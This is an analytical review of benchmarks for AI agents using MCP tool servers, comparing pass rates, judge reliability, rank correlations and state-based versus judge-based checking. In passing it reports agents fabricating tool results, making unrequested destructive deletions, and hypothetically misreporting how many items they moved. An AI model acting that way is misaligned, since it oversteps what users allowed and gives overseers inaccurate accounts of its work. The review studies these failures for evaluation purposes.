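Lei and colleagues ran the 250 tasks of MCPVerse with three sets of tools. In the given-tools setting, the model saw only the servers that the annotators had marked as necessary for the task. The middle set combined the servers needed for all the tasks, and the largest added others that no task needed. These are some of the success rates:

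| Model | Given tools | Over 220 tools | Over 550 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 23.4% (definitions as text) | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56.6% | 52.1% | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 46.8% | 32.2% | – |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |

GPT-5's collapse is probably due mostly to the harness. Its provider's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues put the tool definitions in the prompt as text and had the model write its calls as text too. Claude's score on the middle set fell from 62.4% to 15.1% when they tested it this way, largely because it made up tool results instead of waiting for them. GPT-5 did equally well either way when it had only the given tools, but its low score with 220 tools doesn't show how well it would choose among them with built-in calling.

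(The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro because its published scores with the largest set match GPT-4o's with the middle set in every column. One of them is probably a copying error.)

Some models did better with more tools. Extra tools can help an agent recover from its mistakes, even when the given tools are sufficient for the task. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a data-viewing tool required a true-or-false value for login, but Claude sent text and the call failed. With only the given tools it abandoned the task, but with the middle set it switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and succeeded. ToolBench had shown a similar but much smaller effect when a retriever chose the endpoints.

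Both models with a usable score on the largest tool set scored lower with it. Claude's score fell 18 points, which may be partly because the tool definitions took up about 147,000 tokens of its 200,000-token context window and left little room for results. Qwen's score fell 22 points even with a limit of a million tokens, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

MCPAgentBench tests distractors more directly. For each of its 178 tasks, Liu and colleagues listed the correct tools alongside others that were unrelated or easy to confuse with them. They varied the length of the list for three models. Scores fell only slightly as the list grew, and one model improved a little between 10 and 20 tools. The benchmark compares the agent's calls with a single correct solution, so extra tools can't give an agent another way to pass, and Claude's detour through the web-page tool would have counted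 as a failure.

LiveMCPBench makes the agent search. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, wrote 95 everyday tasks for a collection of 527 tools on 70 servers. The agent describes what it needs, and a search program returns the five best matches. The program ranks each tool by

score = *s*(server) × *s*(tool) × max(*s*(server), *s*(tool))

where each *s* measures how similar a description is to the agent's query. A tool that matches at 0.8 scores 0.32 if its server matches at 0.5, and 0.45 if the server matches at 0.7. A suitable server can therefore lift a tool above one with an equally good description elsewhere.

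MCP's grouping of tools into servers could help with this search. But a developer could also group plain functions and have a language model describe each group, which is how the server descriptions used here were written. The team tested other search settings but never removed the server's score, so their results don't show whether the grouping helps.

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 71% and GPT-5 on 53%, while the other nine models scored between 31% and 48%. All twelve used the same search program, but Claude Sonnet 4 searched about three times per task and ran tools between five and six times. DeepSeek V3, which succeeded on 42% of the tasks, averaged fewer than 1.5 searches and fewer than 1.5 tool runs per task.

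Claude Sonnet 4's success rate also depended on the number of search results: it fell to 64% with only one result per search, as in API-Bank, but was still 79% with ten. Mo and colleagues attribute almost half of the two Claude models' failures to the search program. In one case, the agent needed to convert a video to MP3, and the search missed a suitable tool because it was described as extracting audio tracks. A better model might try different words, but a better search program or tool description would also solve the problem.

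Searching also lowered Claude's success rate in MCPVerse. When Lei and colleagues gave Claude only the five servers that best matched its own descriptions of what it needed, it succeeded on 40.3% of tasks, 22 points lower than with the whole middle set. (The paper's table for this test repeats Qwen's other scores in Claude's row, so this comparison uses the main results.) But GPT-5 did better with search, scoring 45.0% compared with 23.4% when it received the definitions as text.

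These models date from 2025, and later ones seem to search better. In GatewayBench, GPT-5.4 had much less trouble searching for tools than GPT-5.1. Some products, such as Claude Code, avoid long lists of tools anyway. IBM's *mcp integration* warns developers against presenting more than 80 tools at the start and recommends choosing them by the user's role and the task. A score measured with 550 definitions in the prompt may therefore be of little use for judging a product that never shows the model that many.

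### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

The easiest test, which requires no benchmark, is to offer the model the same tools as plain functions and through MCP, record everything that reaches it by each route, and compare the two records. If the records match throughout, the model's task is the same, and pass rates can differ only by chance. Otherwise, a team can use the differences to decide what to test.

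A larger experiment could then separate the protocol from the habits of the people who write servers. It would run the same tasks in four conditions:

| | Plain functions | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions edited by the researchers | Edited, direct | Edited, MCP |
| Definitions copied from public servers | Public, direct | Public, MCP |

Differences along a row would measure the effect of the route, and differences down a column the effect of what developers write. All four conditions would need the same model, tool code, starting data, number and order of tools, search method, call format, and limits on each run. Since the harness can matter so much, the team should repeat the whole experiment with at least one other client.

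The experiment would also need many runs. For pass rates near 50%, measuring a difference to within three points takes about 2,100 independent runs in each condition, though running the same tasks in every condition should reduce that number. With 95 tasks run once each, as in LiveMCPBench, the margin of error on a difference would be about 14 points, so the experiment could easily miss an effect as large as the gain from better tool design in MCP-GRANITE.

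## Do general scores predict success on MCP servers?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the next best evidence is whether models rank in the same order on general and MCP benchmarks. Guo and colleagues, who built MCP-AgentBench, argue that BFCL's rankings do not match those on MCP benchmarks, citing the models developers choose to use.

### The argument from popularity

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, publishes rankings of how much they use each one. Guo and colleagues cite these rankings as a sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can outperform GPT-4o on complex tasks with tools. They add that BFCL, which mostly compares a model's calls with an answer key, can rank the two models very differently.

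MCP-AgentBench doesn't report the two models' BFCL ranks, which version of BFCL it refers to, or any usage figures. Its results do support the claim that Claude is better than GPT-4o, since with built-in tool calling Claude passed 53.0% of the benchmark's queries and GPT-4o passed 30.7%. But those results don't show how the two models rank on BFCL.

Usage is also a poor measure of skill with tools. Many requests to a service like OpenRouter probably involve no tools, and developers have other reasons to prefer a model, such as price and speed. LLM Reference's *Best LLMs for JSON / Tool use (2026)* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50. On MCP-Atlas, the slowest model took an average of 194 seconds per task and the fastest took 27. A developer whose prompts already work well with one model may also stay with it out of habit. If a ranking counts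 tokens, a model that uses more of them for the same work will look more popular.

BFCL's ranking depends on how it weights its categories. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, version 4 gives 40% of the overall score to agentic tasks (web search and memory), 30% to multi-turn conversations, and 10% to each of three simpler categories. Suppose model A scores 40 in the first two categories and 90 in the other three, while model B scores 50 and 75. With these weights, B wins 57.5 to 55. If all five categories counted equally, A would win 70 to 65. A claim that BFCL's rankings differ from experience therefore needs a version and a date.

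### What MCP-Atlas asks of an agent

MCP-Atlas has the largest set of results for recent models on working MCP servers. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the benchmark. It has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each task.

A typical task takes three to six calls, usually to more than one server, and in about a third of the tasks a later call depends on what an earlier one returned. The requests don't name any tools. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools per task, including distractors that mostly come from the same servers as the tools it needs, so it has to pick the right tool and not just the right server.

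In MCP-Atlas tasks, agents only read and analyse information, because changing data on live services would make the benchmark hard to repeat. The Lisbon user's weather question could be a task, but the booking couldn't.

Each server runs in a container, an isolated copy of the software with a fixed version. The harness restarts the container between tasks, but many servers still call outside services that may change. An agent can make up to 100 calls per task, and the harness allows up to five retries after tool errors. Bandi and colleagues use each provider's recommended form of tool calling, so the harness isn't identical for every model.

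### Scoring one answer

The authors of each task break the correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 per task on average. A model judge compares the agent's final answer with one claim at a time and gives it 1 if the answer covers the claim fully, 0.5 if it covers part of it, and 0 otherwise. Then

coverage = (sum of the claim scores) / (number of claims)

and the agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

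In one task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. The user also asks for the start date and locality of the company's own campaign with the highest engagement rate. The campaign data is in Notion, a workspace application, where three campaigns turn out to tie for first place. The reference answer has five claims:

| Claim | GLM-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
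| The paper's title | 1 | 1 |
| Its abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% | 0 | 1 |
| Their start dates | 0 | 1 |
| Their localities | 0 | 1 |
| **Coverage** | **0.4** | **1.0** |

GLM-4.5 found the paper, then looked for the campaigns on a different server that held only data about a construction company. It told the user it couldn't find them, and stopped. GPT-5 searched Notion and reported all three.

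The threshold lets an agent pass despite a serious mistake. If GPT-5 had got every locality wrong, its coverage would have been 4/5 = 0.8, still a pass. With four claims, an agent can get one completely wrong and still pass with exactly 0.75. Suppose the claims for a Lisbon question are that Saturday looks wet, Sunday looks dry, there is a walking tour on Sunday, and it starts at ten. An agent that gets only the starting time wrong passes, even though the user could miss the tour.

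The judge is also instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, and percentages within one point, unless the claim depends on precision. An answer that put the winning engagement rate at 14% might therefore get full marks for that claim.

### Results in May 2026

Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models. Scale publishes pass rates for the full benchmark and for its 500 public tasks. The other 500 tasks are private, but readers can calculate their pass rate from the two published rates.

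| Model | All tasks | Public | Private | Range between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% | 3.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 78.6% | 72.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 79.4% | 71.2% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 4.5 |
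| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 48.8% | 40.2% | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 41.2% | 39.2% | 3.1 |

Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and the average gap across all 20 was 5.6 points. The public tasks are probably just easier. Developers might have trained on them, deliberately or by accident, but o3 Pro has one of the largest gaps, at 8.6 points, and it dates from June 2025, so it almost certainly predates their release. The split still matters for close comparisons. GPT-5.5, for example, is ahead of GLM-5.1 on the public tasks and behind it on the private ones.

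The last column comes from scoring the same answers with three judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with the Gemini judge and fifth with the Claude judge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with the Gemini judge and second with the other two. These judges therefore don't seem to favour models from their own company, but they could still make the same mistakes. In an earlier test, a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge agreed with the majority of three people 78% of the time.

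Changing the threshold can also move a model several places. If a pass requires coverage of at least 0.9, GPT-5.4 drops from seventh place to eleventh and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from tenth to seventh. The stricter threshold also widens the gap between first and fifth place from less than seven points to 12.

### Models released since

By late October 2026, Scale AI listed nine newer models that matched or beat Muse Spark's May score:

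| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | ±2.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.3% | ±2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | ±2.40 |

Muse Spark 1.1's interval overlaps with those of the four models below it, so the order of these five may mean little. Even with 1,000 tasks, MCP-Atlas is becoming less able to separate the best models at its usual threshold.

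Scores from 2025 aren't comparable with these because in April 2026 Scale changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with the limit of 100 calls. Bandi and colleagues reported Claude Opus 4.5 in first place under the old rules, with 62.3%. Under the new rules, it scored 69.8% and came ninth.

### Why runs fail

For each failed task, a language model compares the agent's run with a reference solution and the claims the agent missed. It then chooses one of 11 labels for the main cause. At the pass rates above, the 20 models produced about 6,900 failures. Bandi and colleagues sort the labels into two families:

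| Family | Share of failures | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 36.7% | Wrong arguments, wrong tool, no call, poor recovery from an error |
| Understanding, stopping or synthesis | 63.3% | Misread request, ignored condition, early stop, misread result, results combined wrongly, faulty logic, invented fact |

If these figures are right, the most common problems have little to do with MCP, because a model can misread a request or stop halfway with any kind of tool. Most mistakes in the first family can also happen with any tool. For example, o3 Pro made no call in 40.1% of its failures, or about 220 of the 1,000 tasks. API-Bank found in 2023 that models often failed to make a call when they needed one.

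This supports the view that the important skills are general, but it doesn't show that the existing general benchmarks test them well enough. Much of BFCL scores single calls, which can't reveal whether an agent would stop halfway through a longer task. τ-bench has longer tasks, so it is a better match for the failures in the second family.

The diagnoses are automated, and some failures fit more than one label. When GLM-4.5 searched the wrong server and gave up, Bandi and colleagues classed the failure as a wrong choice of tool. It fits their definition of stopping early equally well, since that includes answering only half of a two-part request. The two labels belong to different families, so the split between 36.7% and 63.3% depends on many such choices.

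The diagnosing model must also pick one of the 11 labels, none of which covers a faulty reference answer, a mistake by the judge or an outage at an outside service. Audits of τ-bench found wrong answer keys, and with 1,000 tasks MCP-Atlas probably has some too, but this method would count the resulting failures as the agent's.

An earlier version of the analysis, which covered older models under the old rules, gave nearly the opposite result, attributing 56.7% of failures to tool use. Models have improved since then, and the harness now helps them recover from errors, but the failure categories also changed. The earlier figures are also oddly regular. Across all 13 models, a lower pass rate always comes with a larger share of failures from tool use, and every share is a multiple of 0.5%. Diagnoses of separate runs would rarely produce such neat figures, so the newer ones are safer to rely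 on.

### How to compare two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences.

To judge how well a general test predicts an MCP test, it helps to know how well one MCP test predicts another. Six models appear in both MCP-AgentBench and the December 2025 results of MCP-Atlas. The MCP-AgentBench scores used here are for ReAct, the only method that all six models completed on that benchmark.

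| Model | MCP-AgentBench | Rank | MCP-Atlas | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.7% | 1 | 12.0% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.8% | 2 | 23.9% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2% | 3 | 35.6% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 4 | 8.8% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 5 | 3.4% | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 6 | 7.2% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so

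ρ = 1 − (6 × 10) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 60/210 ≈ 0.71

That looks like fairly good agreement, but it rests on only six models. Two unrelated rankings of six models would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 14% of the time. To be significant at the 5% level, ρ would have to reach about 0.89, so the squared differences could add up to at most 4.

The harness strongly affects the result. Four of the six models also ran on MCP-AgentBench with built-in tool calling, which is closer to how MCP-Atlas runs them. For those four, ρ is 0.2 with the ReAct scores and 0.8 with the built-in ones, mainly because Qwen3 falls from first place to third. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but both sets of scores come from the same models, tasks and servers.

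MCP-Atlas's own rankings also changed between December 2025 and May 2026, although the tasks were the same. For the eight models in both sets of results, ρ between the two rankings is 0.83, which is significant for that sample size. A general benchmark can hardly be expected to predict MCP-Atlas rankings better than an earlier MCP-Atlas run does. Gemini 3 Pro gained 16 points and moved from fourth to first among the eight, while o3 Pro gained less than one point. The gain for o3 Pro may be small partly because its December run used high reasoning effort and its May run used the default.

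### Tools from one team, tools from many

BFCL scores are hard to compare with current MCP results. According to LLM Reference, the BFCL leaderboard hasn't changed since April 2026, so it has no scores for models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

For recent models, the closest thing to a general benchmark is E-Bench, from July 2026, which Zheng and colleagues built at Tencent. Its tools reach the model through MCP. Otherwise it resembles τ-bench, because one team wrote all the tools around its own databases. Five of its models also have MCP-Atlas scores under the current rules:

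| Model | E-Bench | E-Bench with code | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 62.5% | 83.6% |

The squared differences between the first and last columns add up to 26, which gives ρ = −0.3. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks last of the five on E-Bench but first on MCP-Atlas, so using E-Bench to choose a model for MCP-Atlas's tasks would have ruled out the best of the five.

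With five models, the correlation would be significant only if the two rankings matched perfectly or were exactly reversed. On MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also within 1.4 points of each other, and the intervals of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 overlap. Reordering the first three among themselves and swapping the other two can put ρ anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. These five models therefore can't show whether the two benchmarks agree.

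But Gemini 3.5 Flash's 41-point difference is too large to be chance, and the protocol can't explain it because both benchmarks use MCP. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. An E-Bench task requires about 25 database changes on average, and one wrong change fails the run. MCP-Atlas tasks involve finding information, usually in a few calls, and an agent can pass despite some mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues let agents write programs that call the tools, Gemini's score rose by 20 points, so much of its difficulty probably came from managing long sequences of individual calls.

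Rankings also vary between tasks within E-Bench. Grok-4.5 was the best model on the tasks for a music service, but only average on those for a video game. A company that wants an agent to manage playlists would learn more from the music tasks than from any overall score, whether or not the benchmark uses MCP.

A difference between BFCL's ranking and an MCP benchmark's would therefore be weak evidence that MCP needs its own tests. Two MCP benchmarks can also rank models differently, because of their tasks, harnesses or chance. None of the correlations above includes BFCL, so they don't show whether Guo and colleagues are right about how BFCL ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

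GPT-4o and o3-mini allow one small direct comparison between API-Bank and MCP-AgentBench. Both models scored between 68% and 74% on API-Bank in tests published in 2026. On MCP-AgentBench with ReAct, o3-mini passed 51.2% of queries and GPT-4o passed 27.8%. The API-Bank scores did not predict so large a gap. But API-Bank no longer separates stronger models well, so a harder general test might have revealed the same gap.

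### Why agreement would be hard to interpret

Even a high correlation between BFCL and an MCP benchmark wouldn't be enough to show that general scores predict success on MCP servers. *BenchScope* (2026) compared 109 models on BFCL's 20 categories and found that the categories form only seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, rank models in much the same way. At the level of single test items, nearly all the variation between models lies along one axis.

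That axis could be skill with tools or general ability. If it is general ability, BFCL would predict MCP scores fairly well even if it tested nothing specific to tools, and a mathematics exam might too. A useful comparison would therefore check whether BFCL predicts MCP scores better than a benchmark without tools does.

*BenchScope* also found that one of the categories testing whether a model can avoid calling an irrelevant tool correlates negatively with most of the others. Models that are good at making calls may make them a little too readily. MCP-Atlas can't detect this, because all its tasks need tools and it doesn't penalize unnecessary calls. A company whose users often ask for things its servers can't do should look at that category separately, since BFCL's overall score could easily hide a poor result there.

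With 20 models, as in the May results, a correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant. That would show that the two rankings are related, but a company that relied on the general test would still often choose the wrong model. For the test to be useful in that choice, the correlation would have to be much higher among the few strong models the company is considering, whose scores are closest together.

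## Live servers or fixed copies, and how success is checked

A comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same problem to solve, and live servers make that hard to guarantee. If one agent checks Saturday's forecast for Lisbon on Monday and another checks it on Thursday, the forecast may have changed, and the right day for the tour may have changed too. A fixed copy of the forecast service would give both agents the same answer, and researchers could repeat the test a year later. But a copy contains only the faults its developers put in, so an agent that can't cope with an outage may score as well as one that can.

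Because stored answers go out of date, some MCP benchmarks look up the right answer during the test. Others prepare the data in advance and inspect it after the test, or replay recorded calls.

### How often live results change

ToolBench lost many of its endpoints when services closed or changed, whereas MCP servers more often keep working but return different results. *DynamicMCPBench* measured this by resending the calls from 246 recorded runs to the live servers, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned the same result. Nearly all the others worked but returned a different result, and 0.4% failed because of a changed interface or missing data.

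Another 320 calls failed for reasons the team couldn't identify, so it left them out. If all of these were permanent faults, the share of broken calls would be 26%. A result can also change in ways that don't matter to the task, so the right answer may stay the same more often than the 33% suggests.

Repeated calls to developer tools returned identical results 90% of the time, compared with 25% for government statistics and 19% for science and health. The team never repeated calls to servers that change data, so these figures don't show how long a booking task would stay valid.

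### Looking up the answer during the test

LiveMCP-101 has 101 queries that use 41 servers and 260 tools. One of the easy queries asks for a file listing the five most recently opened unresolved issues in the code repository of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The correct list could change within minutes, so Yin and colleagues store a plan for producing it instead of the list itself. The plan has two steps:

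1. Search the repository for open issues, newest first.
2. Write their titles and links to a file.

During the test, a reference agent follows this plan while the agent under test works from the query alone. A model judge then compares the two results, so the tested agent doesn't have to follow the plan. The plans average 5.4 calls, and experts spent about 120 hours revising them.

The judge scores each result from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. GPT-5 had the highest overall success rate, at 58.4%, but its rate fell from 86.7% on the easy queries to 39.0% on the hard ones.

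Yin and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 30 tasks, using results from six models. Agreement on the final results was above 0.85 on a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses leniently. If the judge gives a score *i* and the expert gives *j*, the disagreement counts as

(*i* − *j*)² / 16

A disagreement between a 4 and a 5 therefore counts one sixteenth as much as one between a 1 and a 5. But a 5 passes and a 4 fails, so the figure may overstate how well the judge and the experts agreed on success.

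Running a reference agent at the same time as the tested agent works better for tasks that look up data than for tasks that change it. If both agents try to book the last place on the Lisbon tour, one will fail because the other succeeded. The reference agent can also run into an outage that the tested agent avoids, and the judge then compares a good answer with a bad reference.

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) checks answers with programs instead of a second agent and a judge. The benchmark has 231 tasks on 11 servers and 84 checking programs. Four of the programs check the format of an answer, 32 compare it with a stored value, and 48 fetch the current value at test time. If a task asks for the price of a future flight, for example, the program looks up the price and compares it with the agent's answer. GPT-5 again did best, with a success rate of 43.7%.

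Luo and colleagues reject model judges because a judge's knowledge doesn't keep up with live data, and because judges can invent facts or favor certain writing styles. The first objection is valid against a judge that has no current reference, but not against the one in LiveMCP-101, which receives a fresh reference with every run.

Programs that check agents' answers can be too strict about format. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 98% of the format checks and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 51%. The right format is necessary when a company feeds an agent's output into another program, but it probably doesn't matter to someone asking for a flight price.

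Scores on MCP-Universe are low partly by design. Luo and colleagues replaced any task that models could easily complete without the servers or could consistently solve with them in five tries. GPT-5's score of 43.7% therefore doesn't mean that it would fail more than half of everyday requests.

MCP-Bench, with 28 servers and 250 tools, also uses live services but relies partly on a model judge. Yin and colleagues object that it has no verifiable correct answers, which leaves the judge to apply a subjective rubric. MCP-Atlas compromises by scoring separate claims, a method Bandi and colleagues chose because it allows partial credit without having to write a full checking program for every task. Because the claims are fixed, the method needs facts that don't change.

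### Preparing the data and inspecting it afterwards

For tasks that change something, a researcher can prepare an account or database in advance and check its state afterwards. MCPMark has 127 tasks of this kind, which begin from 38 prepared states. Each task has its own checking script, averaging 210 lines. Experts altered the final data by hand to make sure the script accepted right outcomes and rejected wrong ones. Each task took three to five hours of expert work.

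MCPMark runs its file and database tasks on fixed local copies, and its Notion and GitHub tasks on the companies' own services. The researchers control what is in the workspace at the start, but Notion can still change how its service behaves.

Models tended to do better on the local tasks. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort passed 76% of the runs on PostgreSQL, a database system, and 42% of those on Notion. Grok 4 passed 58% on PostgreSQL and under 3% on Notion. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because developers can collect training data more easily from local software. That is plausible, but the Notion tasks may also be harder.

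Toolathlon covers more applications and gives the agent vaguer instructions. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from API-Bank's) describes its 108 tasks, which involve 32 applications and 604 tools. In one task, the agent has to find homework submissions in an email inbox, download the Python files, run them, and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management system. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest file counts.

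The task would be much easier with an almost empty inbox. But filling a Gmail inbox with messages from hundreds of people would require hundreds of Google accounts, and someone would have to reset the inbox before every run. Li and colleagues therefore run an open-source mail server in a container. They also run Canvas and an online shop this way, but still use some remote services, such as Google Sheets.

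They also fixed bugs in many of the open-source MCP servers and added missing tools. The scores therefore measure the model better, but a company that installs the original servers will still run into those bugs.

Toolathlon's instructions are short and omit details, like those a user would write. An agent may have to update candidate records from a set of CVs and work out the right format from the existing entries. MCPMark's instructions average 289 words, and Li and colleagues criticize them for often spelling out the steps. Omitting details makes a state check harder to write, because the prepared data must determine every detail that the instruction omits.

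State checks don't depend on how the agent reached the data. Li and colleagues point out that an agent with the right login details could do their tasks through a graphical interface or a command line. The same tasks and scripts could therefore help test whether MCP itself affects success, an effect that none of the experiments described earlier could isolate.

### One task, checked two ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to move the overdue items to a new page called "Overdue". Today is 15 May, and the prepared workspace has one page, "Team tasks":

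| Item | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Renew insurance | 3 May | Open |
| Send invoices | 10 May | Open |
| Order badges | 12 May | Done |
| Print posters | 20 May | Open |

Only the insurance and the invoices are overdue. The badges are past their date but finished, so they should stay where they are. A simple state check might be:

```
pass = items("Overdue")    == {"Renew insurance", "Send invoices"}
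   and items("Team tasks") == {"Order badges", "Print posters"}
```

Here are four possible runs, scored by this check and by a model judge that reads only the final message:

| What the agent did | Final message | Model judge | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved both items | "Done." | May fail it for lack of detail | Pass |
| Copied both items and left the originals | "I moved the two overdue items to a new page." | Pass | Fail |
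| Moved both items and deleted "Print posters" | "I moved the two overdue items to a new page." | Pass | Fail |
| Moved both items to a page called "Late items" | "I moved the two overdue items to Late items." | Probably pass | Fail |

The judge is wrong about the second and third runs because the message it reads is wrong or incomplete. A judge that also read the trajectory could notice the missing or unwanted deletion. The state check catches both mistakes because of its second line. Without that line, it would inspect only the new page and pass both runs.

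The state check is arguably too strict in the last run, since many users would accept "Late items". It also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that moved the right two items but reported moving three would pass. τ-bench partly deals with this by requiring certain information in the agent's messages.

Mistakes like the second one happen in practice. In one of MCPMark's Notion tasks, the agent has to edit some text and change the tags on a set of database entries. DeepSeek V3.1 made some of the edits but missed required tags, so the script marked the run as failed.

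Wu and colleagues call a failure "implicit" if the run ends normally but the result doesn't pass the check. Such failures are more than half of the total for every model they analysed, and over 80% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for Kimi K2. Someone watching for crashes or malformed calls would miss most of them. MCPMark didn't use a model judge, so it doesn't report how many of these runs one would have wrongly passed.

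High agreement between a judge and human raters doesn't rule out this problem, because raters who read the same messages as the judge and never open the workspace can make the same mistake.

### Replaying recorded runs

DynamicMCPBench uses live servers to build a fixed test. An agent first pursues a goal on live servers, and the harness records its calls and their results. A language model then turns the successful run into a list of effects that any solution should produce. When another agent attempts the task, the harness answers its calls from the recording, so every model gets the same data. All the published scores come from these replays.

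One task asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, including a year of share prices. The recorded run fetched the prices with a tool called `download`, but the list of effects also accepts the equivalent `get_price_history`. In the runs behind the published scores, however, any call without a close match in the recording returns an error. An equivalent tool therefore works only if the recorded run also called it, and an agent that solves the task in a new but valid way can fail.

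The program mostly infers the effects from the agent's calls rather than inspecting the data. If an agent moved the overdue items and also deleted "Print posters", it would fail only if the task's author had listed that deletion as forbidden. Such deletions seem rare. On tasks where a destructive tool was available, agents used it in 75 of 8,496 runs, or 0.9%.

Annotators reviewed the program's verdicts on one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and made 975 judgments:

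| | People passed the run | People failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Program passed the run | 488 | 26 |
| Program failed the run | 230 | 231 |

When the program passes a run, human annotators nearly always agree, but they also passed half of the runs it failed. The program passed 53% of the runs in this sample and the annotators passed 74%, so the benchmark's scores probably understate what agents can do.

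*DynamicMCPBench* cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that its scoring is reliable, but that figure measures agreement among the annotators. Cohen's kappa between the scoring program and the annotators, calculated from the paper's table, is only about 0.46. The paper acknowledges that the scoring is conservative and that a check on one model can't show whether this affects the ranking.

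### One success and four in a row

MCPMark resets its data after each run, so researchers can give an agent exactly the same task several times. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort passed an average of 52.6% of the tasks in a single run. It passed 68.5% at least once in four runs, but only 33.9% in all four, a measure called pass^4. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 28.2%, 44.9% and 12.6%.

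The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of tasks. Toolathlon ran each task three times, so its last column is slightly easier to reach:

| Model and benchmark | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on MCPMark | 40 | 44 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on MCPMark | 70 | 41 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Toolathlon | 52 | 34 | 22 |

GPT-5 was quite dependable on a third of MCPMark's tasks. On the 44 tasks it sometimes passed, its average success rate was about 54%.

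Changes in outside services can't explain most of this inconsistency. The 21 PostgreSQL tasks use a local database, yet GPT-5 passed each at least once but only ten in all four runs. On a live benchmark, the same pattern could come from the model or from the servers.

The difference matters most to a company when nobody checks the agent's work. If a person reviews each result and can ask for another attempt, the 68.5% figure is relevant. For an agent that updates customer records overnight without review, a measure closer to the 33.9% figure is more appropriate.

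### Scores so far

These are the best results in each benchmark's own paper:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it decides success | Best model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCP-101 | 101 | Judge compares with a reference run | GPT-5 | 58.4% | – |
| MCP-Universe | 231 | Programs, many of which fetch current answers | GPT-5 | 43.7% | – |
| MCPMark | 127 | State check | GPT-5 | 52.6% | 33.9% (of 4) |
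| Toolathlon | 108 | State check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 20.4% (of 3) |
| DynamicMCPBench | 750 | Program checks effects in a replay | Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 51.2% (of 3) |

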